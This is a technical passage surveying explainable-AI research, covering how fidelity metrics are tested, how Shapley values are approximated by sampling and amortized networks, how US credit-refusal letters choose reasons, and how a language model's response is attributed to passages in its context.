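### Models whose reasons are known

In a decision tree, anyone can see which features led to an output. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover used such trees to check four fidelity measures, including infidelity and faithfulness correlation, in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024). They trained one tree on each of two collections of 52,000 artificial images, where the correct output depended on how many circles, squares and crosses an image contained.

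Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested fidelity measures on explanations of a decision tree's outputs. For each image, the explanation listed the pixels that the tree had checked to reach its output, weighted by impurity, a measure of how well each check separated the training examples. They considered these explanations perfect, so every measure should have given them a perfect score. None did, and the closest was 30% off. The researchers conclude that current measures are not reliable enough for real use.

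However, a list of the features that a tree checked need not predict what happens when those features change. Suppose a tree refuses everyone who earns less than 30,000, then anyone else with a past delinquency. An applicant who earns 20,000 and has a delinquency fails at the first step, so the tree checks only income. If we raise the income to 40,000, the tree still refuses, now because of the delinquency. The tree used income, but changing income alone has no effect, so a removal test that assigns income no importance is working correctly. The impurity weights add to the mismatch because they describe the training data, not a pixel's effect on this particular output. The 30% error is therefore weaker evidence of unreliability than it seems.

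An earlier experiment gives a clearer example of a measure that failed. In *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained decision trees on six datasets and compared the features the trees checked with those LIME and SHAP ranked highest. On the three datasets where the trees predicted a number, the explanations included on average 80–99% of the features the trees checked. They then scored LIME and SHAP with a perturbation test, which changed the features the explanations ranked in the top nine-tenths.

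The test gave identical results for both methods on all three datasets because the perturbations never changed the output. A measure that always gives the same result cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones. One of the trees had 3,515 decision points, so the constant output suggests that the perturbations were too small or the procedure was faulty.

Researchers can also test fidelity measures by editing a model so that they know which explanations match it. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this with explanations that language models write. The experiments changed a model's knowledge and paired the edited model with artificial explanations known to fit it. No measure beat the baseline of 0.50 for every model and task. The most reliable measure, which paraphrases the explanation, did significantly better than the baseline in five of eight measurements.

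### Signals planted in the data

Another option is to generate data for which the correct explanation is known. Moustafa (2025), in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, generated datasets with 48 features in which known rules determine each label, such as a formula that uses only two of the features. Moustafa scored each explanation on how many of the right features it found, how many wrong ones it included and whether it ranked them correctly. To check the score, Moustafa introduced errors into the answer key at levels from 0 to 100%, and the score fell as the errors increased.

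The score measures how closely an explanation agrees with the answer key, which describes how the labels arose. The trained model may have learned something else. If it relies on a feature that is only correlated with the one that determined the labels, a faithful explanation will score lower.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models on random sequences of 20 symbols or words, such as commas and full stops, with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. The trained models did no better than chance, yet six attribution methods still favoured particular positions or symbols in patterns that random noise could not explain.

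Kamp and colleagues expect a method with a strong bias of this kind to be relatively unfaithful too, and they use this expectation to check sufficiency and comprehensiveness. But a model can be wrong half the time and still respond strongly to the first symbol. An attribution that highlights that symbol would then be faithful, even though the symbol contains no information about the label.

### Damaging an explanation on purpose

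Researchers can test a fidelity measure without a perfect explanation by taking a reasonable one and making it worse. A good measure should give the damaged version a worse score. Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity this way by adding noise to explanations. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared six measures on 13 real datasets with four types of model.

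They first turned each explanation into curves that show a feature's effect at each of its values. For example, a curve might show that an income of 20,000 raises the log-odds of default by 1 and an income of 60,000 lowers them by 1. One way they damaged the explanations was to shuffle the effects along each curve, so that the effects kept their sizes but were matched to the wrong incomes.

Selbæk and Hammer's own measure adds up the effects that the curves give for a new case and checks how closely the total matches the model's output. Shuffling the explanations lowered the average R² from 0.80 to −0.42 for SHAP and from 0.54 to −0.22 for LIME. Infidelity failed to detect shuffled explanations. Two other measures, complexity and sparseness, scored damaged explanations better than intact ones. This is less worrying because they are meant to measure how concentrated the attributions are, not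 fidelity.

Infidelity probably failed because the test required the slope of the model's response, while the curves give contributions relative to an average case. The slope was needed to predict well the effects of the small random changes used in the test.

Suppose a score rises by 3 for every unit of a feature, and three applicants have values of −1, 0 and 1. The feature contributes −3, 0 and 3 to their scores, but the slope is 3 for all of them. If we use the contributions as slopes, the squared errors are 36, 9 and 0, with an average of 15. Shuffling the contributions among the applicants only reorders the errors, so the average stays at 15. If we instead reset the feature to 0 and compare the change in the score with the contribution itself, the error is zero for the original contributions and positive for any reordering.

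Infidelity tests claims about slopes, and these explanations are claims about something else, so this case doesn't show that infidelity is unreliable in general. It is easy to misapply because software will calculate it for any list of numbers.

Selbæk and Hammer's measure also has an advantage in this comparison, because shuffling destroys exactly the information it uses. The measure is also sensitive to scale. When they let a regression adjust the size of each curve, the average R² rose from 0.54 to 0.76 for LIME, but only from 0.80 to 0.82 for SHAP. LIME therefore scored low largely because its effects were too small, rather than because its curves had the wrong shape.

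Together, these tests suggest that neither view explains all the disagreement. Decision paths, slopes and contributions are different claims about a model, so better measurement would not make them agree. But a test whose results never change is faulty on any view, and so is a comparison with too few samples to tell two explanations apart. Before using a measure, it makes sense to decide which claim it should check, then change an explanation so that this claim becomes false. If the score doesn't get worse, the measure is unsuitable for checking it.

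### Results that do not carry over to other data

A sound measure can still rank explanation methods differently on different datasets. Selbæk and Hammer compared SHAP with partial dependence curves, which show a model's average output when one feature takes a given value and the others vary as they do in the data. SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, with an average lead of 0.096 in R². On five artificial datasets with independent features, it did worse every time, though only by 0.005.

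They can explain the reversal with a proof that, if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best approximation that can be built by adding separate effects, so SHAP can at best match it. The proof doesn't apply to correlated features, which are normal in real data. A researcher who tested only on artificial data would therefore choose the method that usually does worse on real data.

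Gevaert and colleagues also found that results varied considerably between image datasets, and they recommend repeating the measurements for each new application. In their tests, DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, didn't always beat DeepLIFT, which takes less computation. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested three explanation methods on 32 tabular datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distributions of its features, and more accurate models did not always have better explanations.

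Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to use several different measures and report where they disagree. This is better than relying on one, but counting the measures on which each explanation scores best would be a mistake, because three versions of the deletion test, for example, would count for more than the only measure that checks the relevant claim.

### Choosing the reasons for a refusal letter

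US rules on credit refusals show how far the law can settle these choices. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress amended in 1976, requires creditors to state their principal reasons for refusing credit or making some unfavourable changes to existing credit. Regulation B implements the Act.

The duty still applied after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, and Shanklin and colleagues report that a 2026 final rule also left it in place. That rule removed Regulation B's "effects test", which had allowed challenges to neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, but kept the ban on intentional discrimination.

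Under the bureau's official commentary, lenders may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but they don't have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant. The commentary doesn't prescribe a method for selecting these factors, but it gives two examples. Both select the factors where the applicant fell furthest below an average, which is taken over applicants at or just above the passing score in one example and over all applicants in the other.

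The Wells Fargo method groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It calculates a Shapley value for each factor by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, then lists the factors with the largest values.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the letter with the highest score on a version of faithfulness correlation. The measure resets random groups of factors to the reference profile. It then correlates the fall in the log-odds of default with the share of the letter's reasons that are in the group. If there are m factors, the probability of choosing a group D is proportional to

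$$\kappa(D) \propto \frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

so individual groups that contain very few or nearly all of the factors have the highest probability.

In the earlier example, the applicant's short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to the log-odds, though neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The table compares four possible letters with two reasons each.

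| Reasons in the letter | Average Shapley value | Implied correlation | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Delinquency, utilization | 2.5 | 0.60 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Inquiries, utilization | 2.25 | 0.51 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Credit history, utilization | 2 | 0.43 | 4 | 5.5 |

The Wells Fargo method and sufficiency both select the delinquency and the inquiries. Comprehensiveness selects the delinquency and utilization, because correcting those two would lower the log-odds the most. A lender could defend either letter by citing an established measure.

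The commentary's first example uses a reference profile close to the approval threshold, which gives that choice some legal support. Such a profile also serves one purpose of the letter, to show applicants where they fell short. But the second example uses the average of all applicants, so lenders don't have to choose a profile near the threshold.

The law offers less guidance on joint effects. Dividing them equally avoids counting the same 4 points twice, which makes sense if the principal reasons are those with the largest shares of responsibility for the score, but Regulation B doesn't define them that way. Letters are also supposed to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances, which is a reason to mention utilization. Another purpose is to discourage discrimination by making lenders disclose the real basis of a decision. That rules out invented reasons but doesn't determine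 how to rank two real ones. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking has to justify it on other grounds.

In this example, adding a third reason would resolve most of the conflict. Adding utilization to the delinquency and the inquiries raises comprehensiveness from 5.5 to 9.5, which is the whole difference between the applicant and the reference profile. Adding credit history instead would have the same effect, and both have a Shapley value of 2, so Shapley values give no basis for choosing between them. The choice matters to the applicant because paying down a balance can reduce utilization within weeks, while a short credit history takes years to lengthen.

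## Fast approximations of Shapley values

When a refusal letter ranks factors by their Shapley values, the ranking depends on how accurately the lender calculated those values. An exact calculation requires the model's score for every combination of features. There are 16 combinations for a letter with four factors, but about 10^59 for an image divided into 196 patches.

Shapley values are faster to compute for some models than for others. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute their Shapley values exactly. For certain kinds of model, including trees, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) sets a limit on the error before the calculation starts. For most neural networks, the only practical option is an approximation whose accuracy is less certain.

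Small estimation errors can change the explanation an applicant reads. In the refusal example, recent inquiries have a Shapley value of 2.5 and high utilization has 2. If the two estimates had independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.5, utilization would rank above inquiries about a quarter of the time.

### Sampling orders and subsets

Permutation sampling averages a feature's effect over m random orders of arrival instead of all of them.

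In the small model f = 2a + b + ac, a adds 2 if it comes before c in the order and 3 if it comes after. Both are equally likely, so the standard deviation of a's contribution is 0.5. The standard error of its average over m orders is 0.5/√m, which is 0.1 for 25 orders and 0.05 for 100. The estimate for c has the same error in the opposite direction, because a and c always add a total of 3. A single order is enough for b, which always adds 1.

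KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, turns the problem into a regression. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum to the model's scores for different subsets of features, but it weights the subsets so that the best fit gives the Shapley values:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

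The sum covers every subset except the empty and the full one, and the values φ must add up to v(N) − v(∅). The smallest and largest of these subsets have the highest weights. With ten features, a one-feature subset has 70 times the weight of a five-feature subset. In the small model, all six subsets have the same weight, and the best fit is φ = (2.5, 1, 0.5).

The result is exact only if the regression includes every subset, and Sarpong and Commey note that in practice KernelSHAP samples far fewer. If it drew only {a} and {b} in the small model, the fit would be (2, 1, 1), because the values for a and b must match the scores 2 and 1, and all three must add up to 4. The estimates converge to the exact values as the sample grows. *Shapley Values* (2025) adds that if the model's score is a sum of separate effects, the estimates are exact once the sample determines all the weights.

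Drawing the same order or subset more than once wastes some computation. The small model has only six orders, so using each one once gives the exact answer, while 25 draws with repeats still leave a standard error of 0.1. KernelSHAP often draws the same subset again because it favours very small and very large subsets, of which there are few. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) therefore proposes drawing each subset at most once. It also estimates the remaining sampling error by resampling the subsets already drawn, so a user can report an error margin with the explanation.

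Paired sampling, which uses each subset together with its complement or each order together with its reverse, usually helps more. In the small model, a's contribution is 2 in the order a, b, c and 3 in the reverse order, so averaging the pair gives exactly 2.5.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(Sᶜ) between the score for each subset and the score for its complement. Paired sampling works because it isolates these differences and ignores the rest of the model's behaviour. One pair isn't always enough. If the score were the product abc, the last feature added in each order would get all the credit, so the same pair of orders would give (0.5, 0, 0.5) instead of one third each.

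### Measuring approximation error

Researchers compare an approximation with the exact Shapley values in several ways. Mean squared error compares the sizes of the values, and Spearman's rank correlation compares their order. Cosine similarity compares their relative sizes, regardless of overall scale. Recall@k is the share of the exact top k features that are also in the approximation's top k. The table applies these measures to three hypothetical estimates of the exact values (2.5, 1, 0.5).

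| Estimate | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Recall@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.4, 1, 0.6) | 0.007 | 0.999 | 1 | 100% |
| (5, 2, 1) | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| (2.5, 0.7, 0.8) | 0.06 | 0.988 | 0.5 | 50% |

The second estimate doubles every value, which only the squared error detects. The third has a small squared error and a high cosine similarity, but a letter with two reasons would list the wrong second one. For such letters, recall@k is the most relevant measure if k is small compared with the number of features. Two random lists of five out of ten features, for example, share half their entries on average.

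### Networks that predict Shapley values

Sampling starts again from nothing for every input. An amortized explainer does most of the work once, when it is trained, and afterwards outputs an attribution in a single pass. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained such a network by minimising KernelSHAP's error over many inputs at once:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=E_{x}\,E_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

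Here θ stands for the network's parameters, φ(x; θ) is its output for input x, and the subsets S are sampled according to KernelSHAP's weights. For a classifier, the loss also averages over the possible classes.

Suppose the network outputs (2, 1, 1) for the small model's input and training draws the subset {c}. The model's score with only c present is 0, but the network predicts 1, so training slightly lowers its output for c. Training uses no Shapley values, but Jethani and colleagues prove that a network with the lowest possible loss outputs the exact values if it is flexible enough, the dataset is large enough and the outputs add up to the right total.

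Fast approximations can make their values add up to the correct total by spreading any shortfall equally among them. An output of (2, 1, 0.4) adds up to 3.4 instead of 4, so each value rises by 0.2 to give (2.2, 1.2, 0.6). The value for b becomes less accurate, but the corrected list as a whole is always at least as close to the exact values as the original.

In the 2021 experiments, the sampling methods needed about 200 to 1,000 model runs to match FastSHAP's accuracy on a bank marketing dataset with 17 features. The range was similar for three ways of filling in absent features. On three other datasets, it was 200 to 2,000. Pairing again reduced the number of runs. On those three datasets, the original KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs, and the paired version needed 250 to 1,000.

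These figures leave out training time. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train. It then explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, while KernelSHAP took 454 minutes, so FastSHAP saved time overall only when explaining more than about 1,500 images. On Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs, it saved time after about 135 images.

### Training on noisy labels

A network can learn to predict Shapley values from examples computed for other inputs, but computing accurate values for thousands of inputs takes a lot of computation. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Stochastic Amortization* that rough estimates are good enough for training if they are unbiased, meaning right on average.

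The small model shows why. A label for a based on one random order is either 2 or 3. If the network outputs t, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(t-2)^2+\tfrac12(t-3)^2=(t-2.5)^2+0.25$$

The 0.25 comes from the noise in the labels and is the same whatever the network outputs. The best output is therefore 2.5, although no label has that value. In general, the expected error against unbiased labels equals the error against the exact values plus a constant.

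The network gets only one label per input, so noise has to average out across similar inputs. Noisier labels slow training, and a very flexible network could memorise the noise. Bias is worse because it doesn't average out. If the sampler put c first 70% of the time, the labels for a would average 2.7, and the network would learn 2.7 however many labels it was trained on. Covert and colleagues found that amortization worked poorly with SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias.

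The main test used photographs divided into 196 patches. The network, trained on KernelSHAP estimates, came about as close to the reference values as KernelSHAP does with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although its training labels used roughly a tenth as many. With the same total amount of computation, including training, the network was more accurate than separate KernelSHAP runs for datasets of 250 to 10,000 images. It did about as well as FastSHAP.

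The reference was itself a KernelSHAP run with a million samples. Squared sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the reference should have about 1/25 of the squared error of a run with 40,000 samples, which is accurate enough for this comparison.

### Errors that more sampling cannot remove

You can check a permutation estimate by sampling more feature orders. Rerunning an amortized explainer doesn't provide a similar check, because it gives the same answer every time and its error may have nothing to do with noise.

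One cause of error is the explainer's limited capacity, which more labels would not fix. Suppose a, b and c can each be 0 or 1, and all combinations are equally common. The exact Shapley value of c is 0.5 when a and c are both 1, and 0 otherwise. If the explainer can only add up separate effects of a and c, its best fit is −0.125 + 0.25a + 0.25c. At the usual input, where a and c are both 1, it outputs 0.375 instead of 0.5, and it is off by 0.125 on every other input too.

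Unfamiliar inputs can also cause errors. If c was 1 in every training case, an explainer could fit the data perfectly by learning that c contributes a/2. For a new case with a = 1 and c = 0, it would then credit c with 0.5, although c is absent and contributes nothing. Covert and colleagues found that their network worked on images it hadn't seen, but these came from the same collection as the training images.

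*Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) separates sampling error from network error in a method that uses a neural network to divide responsibility for carbon emissions. KernelSHAP's sampling error converges to zero as the sample grows, but the network's error remains. Averaging over many time periods cancels the network's random errors but not its consistent ones.

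One remedy is to use sampling for inputs where the explainer is unreliable. *Selective Explanations* (2024) uses measures of uncertainty to find these inputs, but warns that replacing the explainer's output with a sampling estimate can increase the error. For example, the explainer that outputs 0.375 for c has an error of 0.125. Permutation sampling has a standard error of 0.5 with one order and needs 16 orders to reach 0.125, so using fewer would usually increase the error. *Selective Explanations* instead treats the explainer's output as an initial guess and combines it with the sampling estimate. This reduced the error even when the sampling estimate was less accurate than the explainer's output.

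### Newer samplers and models that explain themselves

FastSHAP outperformed the samplers available in 2021, but samplers have since improved. Fumagalli and colleagues compared several methods on eight tasks for which they could compute exact Shapley values. One of these methods, LeverageSHAP, is an improved form of KernelSHAP. Another, the tree proxy, fits a set of decision trees to the sampled scores and returns the trees' exact Shapley values. The corrected proxy also adjusts for differences between the trees and the model. Their own method, OddSHAP, uses the trees only to find the most important joint effects, then adds these to KernelSHAP's regression.

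The table gives each method's mean squared error as a multiple of permutation sampling's, with about 100 runs of the model per feature.

| Task (number of features) | LeverageSHAP | Tree proxy | Corrected proxy | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (14) | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Cancer (30) | 0.29 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| Health survey (79) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Crime (101) | 0.28 | 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

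On all eight tasks, OddSHAP's error was at most about a ninth of permutation sampling's. Six of the tasks involve explaining tree models, which should suit methods that use trees, but OddSHAP also cut the error by factors of 13 and 9 on the two neural networks. Like an amortized explainer, the uncorrected proxy may never reach zero error, even with unlimited runs, if its trees cannot reproduce the model.

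Repeating the FastSHAP comparison with these samplers would therefore probably show a smaller advantage for FastSHAP in model runs, although its single pass would still be much faster. But newer methods aren't always better. *Adalina* (2026) presents an estimator for a family of values related to Shapley's and finds that an older, unbiased version of KernelSHAP can be significantly better for the Shapley value itself.

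*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) builds an amortized explainer's output from separate functions of single features or small groups of features, which gave consistently lower errors than FastSHAP on synthetic data with ten features. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) builds the explanation into the model. Its method, ViaSHAP, computes a contribution for each feature, then adds the contributions to make its prediction. Training penalises both wrong predictions and the error that KernelSHAP minimises.

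On 25 datasets, ViaSHAP's contributions were significantly closer to the reference Shapley values than those of a FastSHAP explainer trained on the same model. The best version of ViaSHAP also predicted about as well as leading tree models. But a lender would have to replace its existing model to use ViaSHAP.

*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) applied the idea to a model that handles new tables of data without retraining. The model, ShapPFN, explained 50 cases in an average of 0.06 seconds per dataset, while KernelSHAP took 610 seconds. Two slow datasets account for most of that average, and the typical speedup was about 1,400 times.

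| Version of ShapPFN | R² | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with KernelSHAP's error | 0.963 | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| Trained without it | 0.179 | 0.750 | 0.687 |

Both versions output contributions that add up to the prediction, so the second row is further evidence that completeness doesn't make an attribution correct. The cosine similarity of 0.75 is also misleading on its own, since the R² is only 0.18.

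Sena and Azevedo checked ShapPFN against KernelSHAP, which was too slow to run on datasets with many features. The 14 datasets they used had at most 11 columns, and the rank correlation between the two methods ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. The results therefore don't show how accurate ShapPFN is on datasets with more features, where fast explanations are most useful.

Results for text are weaker. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), an amortized explainer's rank correlation with the reference was 0.61 on restaurant and business reviews and 0.42 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Yet it had the lowest squared error of the approximations tested. A network that predicts values close to the average could have both a low squared error and a weak rank correlation.

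How an absent feature is defined also affects how easy the values are to learn. In their audit, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured a recall@3 of 90% with a baseline of zero, 72% when the fill-in values depended on the features present, and 63% when they came from hypothetical cases with a chosen outcome. They conclude that the differences they found between the variants reflect the definitions rather than approximation error. Their conclusion is convincing for the zero baseline, but less so for the last variant, where the explainer missed the top feature almost half the time.

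### What the reference values represent

Approximation error is measured against a reference, and for large models the reference is usually another estimate. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) uses 4,000 evaluations per feature to compute its reference, or 200,000 for a task with 50 features. The reference in *Beyond Surface Alignment* was also a sampling estimate, so some of the disagreement may come from noise in the reference rather than a fault in the explainer.

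A longer run reduces this noise, but it cannot correct an error that the reference and the approximation share. By default, FastSHAP estimates the score for a subset of features with a second network, trained to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with the same network to get their reference values. If that network's predictions are inaccurate, both sets of values will be wrong in the same way, and the measured approximation error can still be zero.

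Even without such errors, the reference depends on how the method fills in absent features. For example, the lender's model looks only at income and refuses ten of 100 applicants, including eight of the 11 in one postcode. For a refused applicant from that postcode, the score is the probability of refusal.

| Information used | Absent features drawn from all applicants | Absent features drawn from matching applicants |
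|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Postcode only | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of postcode** | **0** | **0.31** |
| **Shapley value of income** | **0.90** | **0.59** |

Both pairs of Shapley values are exact. The second pair assigns credit to the postcode because the postcode helps to predict income, although changing it would never change the decision. A fast method that returned 0.31 would match the second reference but mislead an applicant who wanted to know what the model used.

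The second approach also requires estimating how the features depend on each other. In *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) train one network to estimate these dependencies for every subset of features. They also point out that earlier methods of this kind can introduce their own bias.

Without access to the model, nobody can tell which features it uses. If every low earner lived in the postcode and nobody else did, a model that used only income and one that used only the postcode could make identical predictions for all 100 applicants. The two models' Shapley values would still be completely different if absent features were drawn from all applicants. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) accept this limit in *ExplainerPFN*. Their network takes only the data and the predictions as input, and outputs the most plausible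 attribution given the models it was trained on. They describe the result as true to the data rather than true to the model.

The more accurate approximation doesn't necessarily score better on fidelity tests. Jethani and colleagues couldn't compute reference values for images, so they used deletion and insertion tests, scored by how often a classifier kept its original answer. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP had the better deletion area, 0.42 against KernelSHAP's 0.54, but KernelSHAP had the better insertion area, 0.86 against 0.78. Both methods were estimating the same Shapley values, yet the two tests rank the estimates in opposite orders, and neither test measures how far the estimates are from the exact values.

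Even exact Shapley values may leave out much of what a model does. Enouen and Liu suggest checking this by training an additive model, which only sums the separate effects of each part of the input. On photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary image classifier was right 65.0% of the time, and a model that added up the effects of individual image patches was right 33.2% of the time. They take this as strong evidence that Shapley values oversimplify the classifier. The gap probably overstates the problem, because a patch's Shapley value, unlike its effect in the additive model, can change with the rest of the image. But a better approximation of the Shapley values wouldn't show which patches the classifier used together.

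## Tracing a language model's response to its context or training data

Chatbots often answer questions using documents that a search has added to their input, known as the context. Context attribution measures how much each passage in the context affected the response. A passage can be a paragraph, a sentence or a single token (a word or part of a word that the model processes as one unit).

The exact method is to remove each passage in turn, keep the rest, and measure the effect. If the effect is the change in the log-probability of the original response, the result is a leave-one-out value:

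$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

Here R is the response, Q the question, C the context and sᵢ the passage. *ContextCite* (2024) defines p(R | Q, C) as the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given everything before it. A context with n passages requires n + 1 runs of the model. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) point out in *AttriBoT* that for long contexts this can take orders of magnitude more computation than generating the response.

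*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages the response's probability over every token that could take a given token's place, weighted by how likely each one is there, instead of deleting the token. Like masking a word, this can give a very different result from deletion. Computing the average exactly requires the response's probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, which can contain more than 100,000.

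### The recorded response and a new one

The formula above measures how probable the recorded response would have been without the passage. A researcher can instead let the model write a new response without the passage and measure how much it differs from the recorded one. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) describes both options. The second option needs only the model's text, so it also works when a provider doesn't reveal probabilities.

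Passages can rank in opposite orders on the two effects. Suppose a bank's assistant always gives its most probable answer. A customer asks about the fee for early repayment, and the assistant replies "The fee is 2%", which has a probability of 0.60. The context includes a worked example with a 2% fee, a notice that the fee has risen from 1% to 2%, and an instruction to answer in full sentences.

| Passage removed | Probability of the recorded answer | Fall in log-probability | New answer (its probability) |
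|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.35 | 0.54 | "The fee is 2%" (0.35) |
| Notice of the rise | 0.45 | 0.29 | "The fee is 1%" (0.50) |
| Instruction | 0.05 | 2.48 | "2%" (0.80) |

Removing the instruction changes the probability of the recorded answer the most, and removing the notice changes it the least. But only removing the notice changes what the customer learns. Without the worked example, the model still gives the same answer, though its probability is much lower. Without the instruction, only the wording changes.

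Both measures are valid. The probability reveals support that is too weak to change the answer, while a new response shows what the customer would have read. But if the assistant picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, a new response can differ even when nothing is removed, so a fair test has to average over several responses. The result also depends on how the test measures similarity between responses. "The fee is 1%" and "The fee is 2%" share almost every word, so a measure of general similarity may miss the only difference that matters. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* therefore also offers a measure based on whether one response implies the other.

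### Learning from random removals

ContextCite applies the idea behind LIME to a language model's context. It removes passages at random, each with the same probability, and records the log-odds of the original response. After many runs, it fits a weighted sum to the results with Lasso and uses the weights as the attribution. Lasso suits contexts in which only a few passages matter, and it can work with fewer runs than there are passages.

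Some of the distance between ContextCite's weights and the leave-one-out values comes from a difference in definition, not approximation error, so more runs would not make the weights converge to those values. If each passage has an even chance of removal and the Lasso penalty is negligible, ContextCite's weights for the small model are (2.5, 1, 0.5), the same as LIME's in its widest neighbourhood, while the leave-one-out values are (3, 1, 1). The gap can be wider when passages repeat information. If two passages both state the fee and either is enough, both leave-one-out values are 0, but ContextCite splits the credit equally between them.

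Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use the results of earlier removals to choose which passages to remove next. A multi-armed bandit is the problem of dividing a limited number of plays between slot machines that have paid well and others that might pay better. The method estimates each passage's weight and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. In each round, it draws a plausible set of weights at random and runs the model with only the passages whose drawn weights are positive. It then scores the run by the average log-probability per token of the original response and updates the estimates.

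Pan and colleagues tested the bandit method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. With 40 runs of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top-ranked sentence lowered the average log-probability by 0.521 for the bandit, 0.475 for SHAP, 0.429 for ContextCite and 0.024 for a random ranking. But the bandit hardly improved after 60 runs, and with 100 runs SHAP did better when the top three or five sentences were removed.

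HotpotQA contexts average about 41 sentences, according to Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, so 42 runs, just two more than the budget of 40, would usually be enough to calculate every leave-one-out value exactly. Pan and colleagues didn't include this calculation in their comparison.

They measured both kinds of effect. After removing the top-ranked sentences, they also had the model write a new response and compared it with the old one using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. A low BERTScore means the response changed a lot, which counts in a method's favour. The two measures sometimes rank the methods differently.

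| Model, runs and sentences removed | Method | Fall in log-probability (high is good) | BERTScore (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 runs, top three | Bandit | 0.693 | 0.429 |
| | SHAP | 0.704 | 0.440 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 runs, top five | Bandit | 0.730 | 0.404 |
| | SHAP | 0.747 | 0.422 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 40 runs, top one | SHAP | 0.628 | 0.504 |
| | ContextCite | 0.541 | 0.490 |

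The gaps between the bandit and SHAP are small, and Pan and colleagues don't give error margins, so these two reversals may be due to chance. SHAP's lead over ContextCite in log-probability is larger, but ContextCite ran on a local machine and the other methods ran through commercial services, which could explain part of the difference. The two measures agreed in most of the other comparisons.

These are averages over many questions, so they don't show how often the two effects disagree for individual passages. There seems to be no published comparison that removes the same passages one at a time and reports both effects for each.

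### Faster leave-one-out values

AttriBoT still estimates the leave-one-out value but reduces the computation in three ways. First, it reuses intermediate computations. Most language models process text from left to right, and each layer computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. These depend only on that token and the ones before it. If we remove the sixth passage of ten, the keys and values for the first five stay the same, and only the last four passages need processing again.

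With ten passages of equal length, ten separate runs process nine passages each, or 90 in all. With reuse, the runs process 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0, for a total of 45. The theoretical speedup is therefore 2 times, and Liu, Kandpal and Raffel measured 1.6 times.

This kind of reuse is exact apart from rounding, because recomputing the keys and values for the same opening text with the same model would give the same numbers. Reusing a finished explanation for another input can be inaccurate, because that input may need a different explanation.

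AttriBoT's second shortcut is to score whole paragraphs first, discard those with low scores, and then score the sentences in the remaining ones. If a document has ten paragraphs of four sentences each and AttriBoT keeps two paragraphs, it needs 10 runs on nearly the whole document and 8 on about a fifth of it, instead of 40 on nearly the whole document. This is 3.75 times faster by the formula in *AttriBoT*.

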